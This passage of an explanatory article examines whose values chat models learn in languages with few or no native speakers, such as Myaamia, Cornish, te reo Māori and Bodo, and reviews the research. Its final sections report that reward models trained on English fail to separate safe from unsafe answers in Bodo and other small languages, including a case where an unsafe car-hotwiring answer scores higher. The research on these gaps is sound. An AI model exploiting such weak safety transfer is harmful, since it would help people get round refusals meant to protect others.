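# Whose values a language model learns in languages with almost no living speakers

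## Languages without native speakers, and how a chat model is trained

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary written language. Developers shape how it answers partly by asking people to compare two of its answers and pick the better one. This is part of alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as people want it to. These comparisons require people who can read the answers. Hundreds of millions of people can read English, but only a few hundred can read Cornish, the Celtic language of the far south-west of Britain, and some languages have fewer readers or none. Chat models still produce text in very small languages, and that text reflects judgements about which words are correct and what matters.

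Wesley Leonard's *Eradicating the e-Word* describes how some citizens of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma were making cornbread and needed a word for baking soda in Myaamia, their tribal language. The old dictionaries and stories from which they had learned Myaamia didn't contain one. One way to build a missing word is to look at how related languages express the idea, so Leonard, a linguist and citizen of the tribe, asked a senior scholar of the Algonquian family, to which Myaamia belongs. The scholar thought it was pointless to ask because the language was so far gone.

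Today the cook could ask a chat model, in Myaamia, what to call baking soda. Suppose the model replies with a plausible noun and a line of encouragement. Probably nobody at the company that built it speaks Myaamia, and very few people anywhere could have told the developers whether the noun was a good one. So who taught the model to answer that way?

### Who still speaks these languages

Whose values a model learns in these languages depends first on who is left to teach. Some of the languages still have a few native speakers, people who learned them at home as children. Only elderly people speak Zazao, in the Solomon Islands, and fewer than 50 fluent speakers of Seneca remain in western New York, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025). Manchu, the language of China's last imperial dynasty, was down to a few hundred native speakers by the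 1980s and has very few now, though *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a steadily growing number of people who speak it as a second language. In such cases somebody can still say from childhood memory whether a sentence sounds right, but that person may be very old and may not want to spend time rating software.

A dormant language has no native speakers but does have a heritage community, the people who count the language as their own by descent, whether or not they speak it. Many communities prefer to say that the language is sleeping. Myaamia was dormant from roughly the 1960s to the 1990s. Wampanoag, the language of the Wampanoag people of eastern Massachusetts, had been without fluent speakers for some 150 years by 1993, when Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe, co-founded a project to revive it. She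 had no fluent elders to record, and no one knew what the language had sounded like.

A dormant language becomes a revived language once people take it up again, and most of its users are new speakers, who learned it later through school, classes or self-study. Baird worked out a Wampanoag grammar from related languages and from 17th- and 18th-century documents, including land deeds and a missionary's translation of the Bible. At least 500 students have since taken classes. The Saturday Evening Post reports her estimate that about nine people now know enough to teach others.

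Estimates of the number of Cornish speakers depend on who counts as a speaker. Cornish dropped out of community use by the end of the 18th century, and its revival began in the early 20th. Cornwall Council's draft *Cornish Language Strategy 2026-2036* (2026) reports around 500 people with advanced knowledge and "a handful of mother-tongue speakers". A 2018 study cited by Radio Exe found that more than 3,000 people in Cornwall knew at least a few words and phrases. In the 2021 census, 471 people listed Cornish as their main language, but Minority Rights Group warns against treating that figure as a count of speakers. The relevant figure for judging a model's answers is the 500 people with advanced knowledge, though it is probably too high.

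Ned Maddrell, the last traditional native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974. According to Isle of Man Today, the 2021 census counted 2,223 people with some understanding of Manx, including anyone able to speak, read or write it. No newer figure is available yet because the full report on the 2026 census is due in June 2027 (Curphey, 2026, *Isle of Man's population could be on the rise*). A 2010 estimate found only about a hundred highly fluent speakers, and although that group has probably grown, it is likely still a small part of the total.

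All four revived languages have a few native speakers again. Some Miami children acquire Myaamia at home alongside English, and Baird raised her daughter Mae, born in 2004, in Wampanoag, making Mae its first native speaker in more than a century. People usually defer to native speakers because their usage was passed down through an unbroken line of speakers, but Mae's comes from her mother's study of deeds and a Bible. People in several revivals disagree about whether such a speaker's judgement should outrank that of a careful new speaker.

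Sumerian is different because no living community claims it by descent, so nobody can object that a model is misusing their people's language, though specialists can criticize its grammar. Sumerian dropped out of everyday speech some four thousand years ago, and scribes in ancient Iraq went on writing it for many centuries afterward.

Te reo Māori, the Māori language of New Zealand, fits none of these descriptions because it has many speakers. *State of Te Reo Māori* gives 213,849 in 2023, the most ever recorded, and RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024) puts that at 4.28 percent of New Zealanders. The share of Māori who speak it has stalled or declined, depending on the account. Te reo is relevant here because the Māori debate over data sovereignty is more developed than any other. Data sovereignty is the claim that a people should govern how data from its language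 is collected and used.

### Why communities reject "dead" and "extinct"

Linguists once classed Myaamia as extinct, and some still do. Miami people find the word so demeaning that some of them call it "the e-word". In *Refusing "Endangered Languages" Narratives*, Leonard (2023) argues that the word is misleading because, unlike an extinct animal, a language can come back into use as long as records survive and somebody is able and free to learn from them. The word also makes funding classes look like a waste of money. Calling the language extinct leaves out why people stopped speaking it, and suggests that the harm is over. United States agents forced Leonard's ancestors off their land in Indiana in 1846, and government boarding schools later punished children for speaking tribal languages.

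The older usage had a reason. In a 1992 essay that Leonard quotes, the linguist Michael Krauss wrote that languages children no longer learn are "already doomed to extinction" unless something dramatically reverses the course. Reading old documents does not fully restore what is lost when a language stops being passed down. Leanne Hinton, a linguist who has spent much of her career on revitalization, told The Saturday Evening Post that she does not expect these languages to become the everyday speech of whole communities again.

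But "extinct" has been a poor prediction of what happens to a language. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, reclassified Cornish as critically endangered in 2010 because "extinct" was no longer accurate. "Dormant" also means that a language has no native speakers, but doesn't imply that this is permanent, so it seems the better term even for someone unpersuaded by the rest of Leonard's argument.

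In *AI and Endangered Languages*, Anna Belew, who directs the Endangered Languages Project, says that chat models repeat this vocabulary because journalists describe languages as "dying" or in need of "saving" and their articles go into the training text. ChatGPT wrote the article's opening sentence, which describes many languages as "at risk of disappearing within a generation".

Engineers call a language "low resource" when little digital text or audio exists in it. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a talk for the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, Mahelona (2022) calls the term insulting to a community whose native speakers are still alive and proposes "under resourced" instead.

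### How training shapes an answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly all of a model's ability in a language originates in this stage, as do its facts and opinions. Small languages make up a minute part of the text. Cornwall Council acknowledges in its draft strategy that Cornish lacks the large datasets needed for automated translation at scale, although it has an online dictionary of over 20,000 words and a weekly radio bulletin. To produce a Myaamia noun for baking soda, a model would have to draw on whatever Myaamia text the developer happened to collect, along with text in related languages and many English recipes.

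After pretraining, the network can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer a question. Given one question, it may produce five more. So the developer fine-tunes it to predict good replies to sample requests, written by people or, increasingly, by other models. This training gives the model its helpful tone and its tendency to decline certain requests.

Writing good answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker. In the next step the model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater records which is better. Such records are preference data. From them the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, or score. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

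P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. Suppose answer A to the baking soda question offers a new Myaamia word and explains how it is put together, while answer B gives only the English term. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 percent. A gap of 3 would give about 95 percent, and equal scores would give exactly 50 percent.

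In training, the developer works in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for scores that make them likely. The training procedure widens the gap in A's favour a little each time a rater picks A and narrows it each time a rater picks B, taking a larger step down if the reward model had strongly favoured A. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the gap settles near 1.

In the last step, the chat model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, and many now have a model do part of the rating using a written list of principles.

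The formula does not account for whether the rater could read the answers. If people who know no Myaamia compared Myaamia answers by guessing, their choices would split evenly, the gap would go to zero, and the reward model would learn nothing about which Myaamia is better. It would still score any Myaamia text, as it does any other text. Companies rarely publish how many comparisons they collect in each language, so it is uncertain who taught the model to answer the cook. Most likely it was people comparing answers in English and a few other widely spoken languages, whose preferences then carried over, an effect researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

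Some of the people best placed to supply comparisons in Cornish have refused in advance. Kowethas Yeth Kernewek's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) commits this Cornish language society to using no generative AI and to keeping all data it holds out of AI training. In the open letter *Call for Cornish language orgs to reject GenAI* (January 2026), 52 signatories ask every organisation working with Cornish to take no part in the technology. They include learners as well as teachers and poets, so their number cannot be compared directly with the 500 advanced speakers, but in a community this small even a few dozen refusals could matter. Attitudes on the Isle of Man seem more relaxed. When Google Translate added Manx and got words wrong, the cultural body Culture Vannin asked people to give the tool time, according to Three FM's *Give AI tool time to learn Manx, says Culture Vannin*.

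### Three things people call values

A model's "values" in a small language can mean any of three things, and people often move from one to another in the same argument. Its moral outlook is the judgements its answers express about what is right, wrong or important. Its conduct rules determine what it helps with, what it refuses and what it warns about. Usage norms determine which words, spellings, forms and styles count as good in a language. They belong among the values because somebody has to set them. Cornish speakers, for instance, had several competing ways of writing the language until 2008, when they established a Standard Written Form so that the different camps could work together.

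Errors of usage are the easiest to document because a speaker can point to the wrong word. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) studied translations into Irish by large language models, the kind of network behind chat models, and found invented nouns and verbs. The nouns alone fell into six patterns. Irish has many speakers who can catch such errors, but Guernésiais, the Norman language of Guernsey, has few. Yan Marquis, a fluent speaker who teaches and translates Guernésiais, told Bailiwick Express that AI translations can seem authentic while filling gaps with French or the language of neighbouring Jersey.

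Automatic scoring does not reliably catch the problem either. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) trained models to turn formal descriptions of meaning into sentences in several languages, four of them Indigenous languages of the Americas. On BERTScore, which measures how closely a generated sentence matches a reference sentence, the output reached 0.799 for Navajo and 0.780 for Arapaho, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers found these scores encouraging until they consulted speakers of both languages and concluded that even their best models were producing gibberish. These were small, specialised models, and a large chat model might well do better, but the score alone would not show whether its sentences made sense.

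A model's moral outlook can be wrong even when its usage is perfect. Suppose it tells the cook, in faultless Myaamia, to use the English word for baking soda because the records have no Myaamia one and, with so few speakers, a new word is hardly worth the trouble. This reply follows any ordinary conduct rules, since it is harmless, answers the question and is honest about the gap in the records. But it expresses the same judgement of importance that the senior scholar gave Leonard, who sees the worth of reclaiming the language as self-evident.

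A second version of the reply warmly encourages the cook but supplies a noun with an ending that no Myaamia word has. Leonard could share this reply's outlook, but its usage is wrong. A rater who saw only English translations could object to the first reply but would miss the error in the second, because the translation would read "baking soda".

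## The written record a model learns a small language from

A model can learn Myaamia or Cornish only from text written in it, and outsiders wrote much of the text in small languages. Missionaries translated scripture, scholars took down word lists and stories, and officials issued laws and notices. In the past two decades hobbyists and translation programs have added a good deal more. All of this text reflects somebody's idea of good usage, and some of the writers also wanted to spread a message.

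### Missionaries, collectors and officials

For many small languages, the Bible is the longest text there is. It exists in more than 2,000 languages, it is usually free to copy, and its numbered verses make it easy to match a sentence with its translation. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) recounts how much of it ends up in training data. A check of an early version of MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text, covered 498 languages and found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37.

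Researchers have also sought out religious text. One collection, JW300, holds about 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages, mostly from the magazines *Awake!* and *Watchtower*. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, trained translation programs on it until 2023, when lawyers advised that this breached copyright. The network asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they declined.

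Many of the translators wanted to win converts, and this has had consequences outside computing. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), whose first author belongs to the community of Zoquipan in western Mexico, describes how Christians there set off a conflict within the community by using a Bible from SIL, a US-based translation organisation. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) found that at least twelve of the papers it covered used religious text, and warns that the vocabulary of such text is archaic and unlike everyday, medical or legal language. Researchers can easily miss this weakness. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) points out that one team trained translation models for more than 1,000 languages on Bible text and then tested them on other Bible text.

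Developers disagree about what to do with religious text. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) left all of it out of its training data because of the Bible's part in colonial history, and used only material whose authors had consented. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) instead used the Christian Bible as a baseline. When it counted offensive words in its training data, it subtracted the rate found in the Bible in each language. This was practical because the Bible has roughly the same content in every language, but it made a missionary text the zero point for offensiveness.

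People who collected words and stories usually had less of a message to spread, but they chose what to ask about. Around 1700, French Jesuits compiled the earliest large dictionaries of the language that includes Myaamia. In the 1890s, Albert Gatschet, a linguist working for the US government, recorded stories and vocabulary. The Jesuits worked too early to ask about later products such as baking soda, which went on sale in the 1840s. A model trained on such records will learn the words for whatever interested a priest or an ethnographer.

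Governments produce text in small languages partly because the law requires it. Mexico and Bolivia, for example, recognise Indigenous languages as national languages, which obliges the state to translate its laws and documents. A translator's choice of word can have large political effects. In 1840 the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the Treaty of Waitangi, an agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, into Māori. The chiefs cede "sovereignty" in the English text, but the Māori text uses *kawanatanga*, or governance, a word built on "governor". New Zealanders still argue about how much the chiefs agreed to give up.

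### The Waikato study of te reo

Te reo has a far richer written record than Myaamia or Cornish. It includes the Māori Bible, historic newspapers, the Māori parts of parliamentary debates, government documents, university theses and Wikipedia articles. University of Waikato researchers gathered these texts for *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a study of whether Māori could build and run their own models on affordable computers inside New Zealand. They also examined the Māori portion of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found that the text was poor and often wasn't Māori at all.

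To train a model to answer questions, the researchers needed sample requests with good replies, but they could find no high-quality set in Māori. They ran about the first 30 percent of Alpaca, an English set, through Google Translate, although a native speaker said such translations tend to be poor. An OpenAI model had written Alpaca's replies, so the Māori replies were both written and translated by machine.

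The results were bad. A version of Meta's Llama 2 trained partly on these examples described the Treaty of Waitangi as an 1840 agreement between the governments of India and Asia. Asked what school is good for, it repeated the word *momo* ("kind") over and over. A different model, T5, wrote *tngata* instead of *tāngata* ("people") because its vocabulary of word pieces came from English text and had no ā. When the researchers gave unmodified models a Māori document to consult, most of the answers were still useless, though one model, NeMo, gave reasonable ones. Most of the models were small, and none was newer than July 2024. The researchers credit other AI models with high proficiency in te reo.

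The team also trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to tell the machine-translated Alpaca examples from a collection of authentic Māori. It was correct about 98 percent of the time, though it tended to flag short sentences as machine-translated whatever their origin. This suggests that developers could filter some machine-translated Māori out of their training data. But the two sets differed in subject as well as origin. The study's sample of authentic text is a ceremonial greeting, and its machine-translated sample is a request for an algorithm. The classifier may have learned partly to tell speeches from computing exercises, and it might do much worse on a machine-translated speech.

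In the study, "ChatGPT reo" means Māori that is fluent but culturally wrong. The worry is that such text could displace the way Māori people actually use the language. The phrase appears only in the closing summary, next to several percentages that the experiments do not support. The experiments mostly produced visibly broken Māori that a speaker would reject at once. "ChatGPT reo" is a useful name for a harder problem, but the study doesn't demonstrate that problem.

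### Wikipedia pages by people who did not know the language

Developers routinely include Wikipedia in training data because they assume its text is clean, but in small languages it often isn't. Kenneth Wehr, who grew up in Germany and studied Greenlandic in Copenhagen, took charge of the Greenlandic edition when it had about 1,500 articles, and he began by deleting almost all of them. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025) calls the edition a "mirage". People who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with machine translations, and one entry listed Canada's population as 41. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, many pages looked plausible only to outsiders.

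Wehr later proposed closing Greenlandic Wikipedia, and Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted the proposal on September 12, 2025. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and machine text generation kept producing nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The committee also noted that people in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps editions that are not ready to launch.

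Other editions have similar problems. The magazine audited the one in Inuktitut, a related language of Arctic Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. People can also fill an edition with bad text without machine translation. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote nearly 23,000 articles in the Scots edition, about a third of its total when the story broke in August 2020. Robert McColl Millar, a linguist at the University of Aberdeen, said that they showed "a very limited knowledge" of Scots, modern or older. Volunteers deleted most of them, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. More than a million people speak Scots, so having many competent readers evidently doesn't keep an edition accurate if few of them check it.

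Machine translation errors can feed back into training data. A volunteer fills an edition with machine translations, and a developer collects the pages as examples of the language. The next model learns the pages' invented words and odd grammar as if they were correct, and another volunteer uses that model to write more pages. In English, good text would far outnumber the errors. But if a language has 1,000 good pages online and volunteers add 2,000 faulty ones, two-thirds of the pages used to train the next model will be faulty.

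Parts of this loop have decent evidence. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites earlier findings that some small Wikipedia editions contain machine-translated text that native speakers cannot understand, and that poor data usually produces poor models. Its researchers judged it infeasible to have native speakers check more than 340 editions, so they used automatic filters, which may well miss meaningless sentences that look fluent. Tracing one invented word from a page into a model and back onto a page would require access to the training data, which companies rarely give.

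A community can keep a Wikipedia edition sound, but the work may be slow. The edition in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Wikimedia Incubator and was inactive for many of them. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), a group revived it by mobilising the community and providing technical training, and Wikimedia recognised it in January 2026.

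### What GPT-4o knew of Comanche

Comanche, a language of the southern Great Plains, has fewer than 50 fluent speakers. Alvarez C, Karajeanes and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies*, collected 412 Comanche phrases from public sources and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what language each was in. Without examples, it got 56 right, or 13.5 percent. In a second test, on 100 of the phrases, they first showed it one Comanche phrase alongside an English one, and accuracy rose to 91 percent. With three such pairs, it reached 100 percent.

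The first figure suggests that GPT-4o had seen very little Comanche, or little that was labelled as Comanche. The later figures show less than they seem to, because the only other language in the examples was English, so a model could score perfectly by answering "Comanche" whenever a phrase wasn't English. Newer models would probably do better without help. Naming a language is also much easier than writing it, and the test did not measure moral outlook.

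The same project shows how easily machine-made text can enter a tiny written record. The researchers had GPT-4o translate sentences for which they already had a human translation, and kept its versions for their dataset if they scored at least 0.1 for similarity to the human ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. They set the threshold this low because the task was hard, and planned to raise it. They have put the full dataset online, where anyone collecting Comanche text can find it. The one community member they interviewed said that the language had not been passed down to him, so he could not correct the translations.

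### Whether outsiders' text gives a model outsiders' values

If missionaries wrote most of the text in a language, a model might reproduce their values when it answers in that language. Hutchinson comes close to saying this when he writes that models "have a propensity to reproduce cultural values encoded in their training data", but he offers it as a reason for care and does not test it on any model.

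The inference is strong for usage norms, because a model can learn the words of Guarani Mbya, for instance, only from text in Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil and its neighbours. Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) built translators from this language into English for *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*. Training on the Bible alone was not enough to translate everyday sentences from a dictionary. Training on both the Bible and dictionary sentences worked best, but it left measurable traces of Bible text in the translations. The researchers saw this as a reason to hesitate before giving the translator to an Indigenous community.

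The case is much weaker for moral outlook. Speakers of these languages wrote part of the record themselves. Wampanoag people wrote many of the land deeds that Baird studied, and Māori ran some of the historic newspapers in the Waikato collection, while the government and churches ran others. Speakers can also keep a word that outsiders introduced and use it for other purposes. When Llama 2 garbled the Treaty of Waitangi, it called the treaty a *kawenata*, from the English "covenant". The same word is in the Māori title of the New Testament, but Māori speakers now use it for many kinds of agreement, so its use here is no evidence of how the model would answer a moral question.

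A model's opinions may also come from text in other languages. Most of its training text is in English and other widely spoken languages, so it could easily learn its Māori vocabulary from the Bible and its views on marriage or burial from American websites.

There is some evidence against the inference, though not much. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) trained speech recognition models on recordings of the New Testament and found "only little bias" in the language they produced, compared with models trained on other material. But a speech recogniser writes down what somebody else said, which leaves little room for values to affect the output, whereas a chat model has to produce the content of its answer as well as the words. Much the same limitation applies to translation, and so to the Guarani Mbya study and to *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible*,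 a University of Washington thesis on translating Yucatec Maya into Spanish.

In a proper test, researchers would train one copy of a chat model on the Bible in a small language and another copy on an equal amount of text by members of the heritage community, keeping all other training the same. They would then ask both copies the same moral questions, in the small language and in English. People who read the language well would judge the answers without knowing which copy had written them. If the answers differed only in the small language, the written record would be the likely cause. If both copies gave the same answers, their outlook probably came from elsewhere.

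Nobody appears to have published such a test for a language with few speakers. It looks feasible for te reo, since the newspapers, theses and debates could supply the second set of text. It would be much harder for Wampanoag, because the missionary's Bible makes up a large part of the existing text.

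## Values carried over from larger languages

A small language often has too little written text for a model to learn opinions from, and almost nobody has rated answers in it. The outlook in the model's answers therefore probably comes from larger languages through cross-lingual transfer. Developers rely on this transfer because they cannot collect comparisons of answers in every language their models write.

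### How behaviour gets from one language to another

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. Researchers can record these numbers, called internal representations, and compare them across languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a three-step process that several teams have proposed. The early layers turn the words of a question into representations of concepts, the middle layers work on those concepts, and the late layers turn the result into words of the output language. If this is right, a question about baking soda should have similar representations in the middle layers whether it is asked in Spanish or Russian.

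*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) tested this by running 5,000 sentences in five languages through Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Each language started in its own region, and the regions moved closer together toward the middle layers. Japanese and Korean, which are more distant from English, never fully merged with the rest.

The shared region is usually biased toward English, and researchers disagree about why. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) gives two explanations. The model may translate a question into English before working on it, or its concepts may be biased toward English because most of the training text was in English. A version of Llama adapted to Chinese worked mainly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, so the bias toward English comes from its share of the training text. Under either explanation, the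 dominant language could affect how a model judges a question from somewhere else.

Tuning changes these same layers. If raters comparing English answers prefer the ones that decline to help with a burglary, training adjusts the network so that the concept of burglary tends to lead to a refusal. A Swahili question about burglary reaches the same middle layers, so the model may decline in Swahili too, even though nobody rated a Swahili answer. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that reward models trained only on English comparisons often rank answers correctly in other languages, though most of that research covered languages with plenty of text. If the early layers turn a Myaamia sentence into the wrong concepts, the sentence won't trigger the refusal that the model learned in English.

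### One outlook, or one for each language

The shared middle layers suggest that a model should apply the same moral outlook in every language, probably the one it learned from English text and from raters who read English. It would then judge a quarrel between a son and his parents the same way in Hindi as in English. But a question in Hindi may also lead the model to draw on what it learned from Hindi text, in which case its judgements should shift with the language of the prompt. In Wampanoag, they could shift toward those of the missionary's Bible.

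Both predictions seem partly right. Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that English influenced models' moral judgements in other languages, but the judgements still varied considerably between languages.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing very small languages. They drew on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They put 460 such dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages, including Māori, Hawaiian and Latin. Most models' choices varied clearly with the language. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, always spared humans over animals in most languages, but gave more weight to animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino.

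The models' preferences were no further from people's in languages with fewer speakers. The researchers measured this distance on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.57 in Maltese, and for most models the score had almost no correlation with the number of speakers.

This is encouraging, but weak evidence about Latin, Hawaiian or Māori. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the questions. When they paid people to rate the translations in 44 languages, Latin was among the four worst, and nobody rated Hawaiian or Māori. A model that misread bad Latin and chose more or less at random would also appear to judge differently in Latin. The human answers were grouped by country, so the study had no separate figure for Māori speakers' views. Developers have also since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several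 versions of Llama 2 and 3.

### What changes when the language changes

Three newer studies used larger languages, where the researchers had better questions and could look more closely at the answers.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 publicly downloadable models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The revised study includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026, and older models that now have successors, such as Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2. Two of its four sets of moral questions were English in origin and one was Chinese. For the fourth, UniMoral, people had judged dilemmas separately in each of the six languages.

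UniMoral compared models' answers in each language with those of that language's speakers, so a higher score in English can't be explained by English speakers having supplied all the right answers. The models still agreed with people best in English. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Even on the Chinese questions, they did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

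A low score in Hindi could mean that the models brought a foreign outlook to Hindi dilemmas, or just that they were worse at Hindi. To find out more, the researchers examined the reasons that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts. It mostly weighed consequences in five of the six languages and appealed more to duty in Hindi. Appeals to divine command were rare in every language, including Arabic. This looks like one outlook with local variations. But another model classified the explanations, and the expert who checked its work looked at just 40 of them.

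Farid and colleagues also traced phrases in the answers of OLMo 2, whose training text is public. The matching web pages were mostly in the language of the answer. However, only about 3 percent of the words in the English answers came word for word from the training text, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. A matching phrase does not prove that a page shaped a verdict, but the result is some evidence against the idea that a model must take its outlook from whoever wrote the text in a given language.

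Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can reason in a different language from the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. They used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 (all since superseded), judged each story in all four combinations of English or Chinese text and English or Chinese reasoning. The study tested four more models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, only with the story and reasoning in the same language.

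Changing the language of reasoning had about twice the effect of changing the language of the story. On the Reddit stories, it changed the share of verdicts against the storyteller by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the story's language. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. The effect of the reasoning language varied widely between models. It was more than 20 points for Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and less than 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

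Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. In one case, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

Yet the models' priorities hardly changed. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness affected each model's verdicts, and ranked them. The rankings in different language conditions had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order. They concluded that the models kept their priorities and changed how harshly they judged. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the reasoning language "activates genuinely different moral frameworks", but that is hard to reconcile with the rankings, which seem the better evidence. The leniency may not reflect Chinese values at all,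 because the models' Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts.

The language of a question may change a model's advice more visibly than its verdicts. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no hint of the asker's culture. They gave the requests to five models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. The models were Qwen3-14B, which Qwen3.5 has superseded, Magistral, Sarvam-m and two sizes of Cohere's Aya. Another model judged the answers and gave lower scores to those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. The researchers then translated all the answers into English and had the judging model assign each one to a culture. It usually picked the culture associated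 with the original language.

All three studies found that the language of the prompt affects the answers, so the simplest version of the single-outlook idea, that a model answers the same way in every language, is wrong. Jain and Chopra found local context in the answers, while Farid and colleagues found little sign that verdicts followed the values of local people. These findings are compatible, since a model could recommend an Indian bank to somebody asking in Hindi and still take an American view of debt.

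Findings about priorities conflict more directly. Li and colleagues found them stable across languages, but in Farid's study, wording associated with loyalty made models more likely to call an act permissible in Hindi and less likely in English. Some of this difference may arise because Farid's team detected such wording with a word list they had translated from English. But their English and Chinese results followed the same pattern, so the two studies agree on the only pair of languages they both cover. The stability that Li and colleagues found may be limited to English and Chinese.

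Overall, changing the language of the prompt changes a model's judgements, but does not reliably bring them closer to those of the language's speakers. A model could therefore answer differently in a heritage community's language without reflecting that community's outlook.

### Conduct rules in Bodo, Twi and Hausa

Conduct rules may not carry over well to smaller languages, even though developers write them down and train for them on purpose, which should make them easier to carry over than a moral outlook. Ghosal and colleagues translated an English request for instructions on hotwiring a car, along with a safe and an unsafe answer, into Hindi and into Bodo, a language of north-east India. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it scored the safe answer −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of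 1.19 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 77 percent that a rater would choose the unsafe answer.

The reward model's scores for safe and unsafe Bodo answers overlapped heavily across the whole test set. The researchers also tested Santali, Manipuri and Odia, and a second reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. In most of their tests, the reward models picked the better answer only about half the time, no better than guessing.

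Their remedy, RELIC, shows the reward model some worked examples before it scores an answer. A search program picks pairs of good and bad answers in larger Indian languages, such as Hindi or Bengali, that should help the reward model tell good from bad in Bodo. The reward model itself does not change. On a set of safety questions, the Llama 3.1 reward model picked the better answer this often:

| Language | Without examples | With RELIC |
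|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 77.7% |

Despite these gains, the reward model was still wrong about more than a third of the Bodo pairs when it used RELIC. The search program also has to learn from Bodo examples that someone has marked as good or bad. The researchers made theirs by translating English data and checking it by hand, so RELIC reduces but does not remove the need for people who can read Bodo. Meta has since released Llama 4, and newer reward models may do better.

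A chat model might refuse harmful requests in Bodo even if a reward model cannot score Bodo, because the chat model could have learned to refuse from English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for this transfer in chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless English requests and treated the average difference as a refusal signal. Then they measured how much of that signal appeared when the harmful requests were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili.

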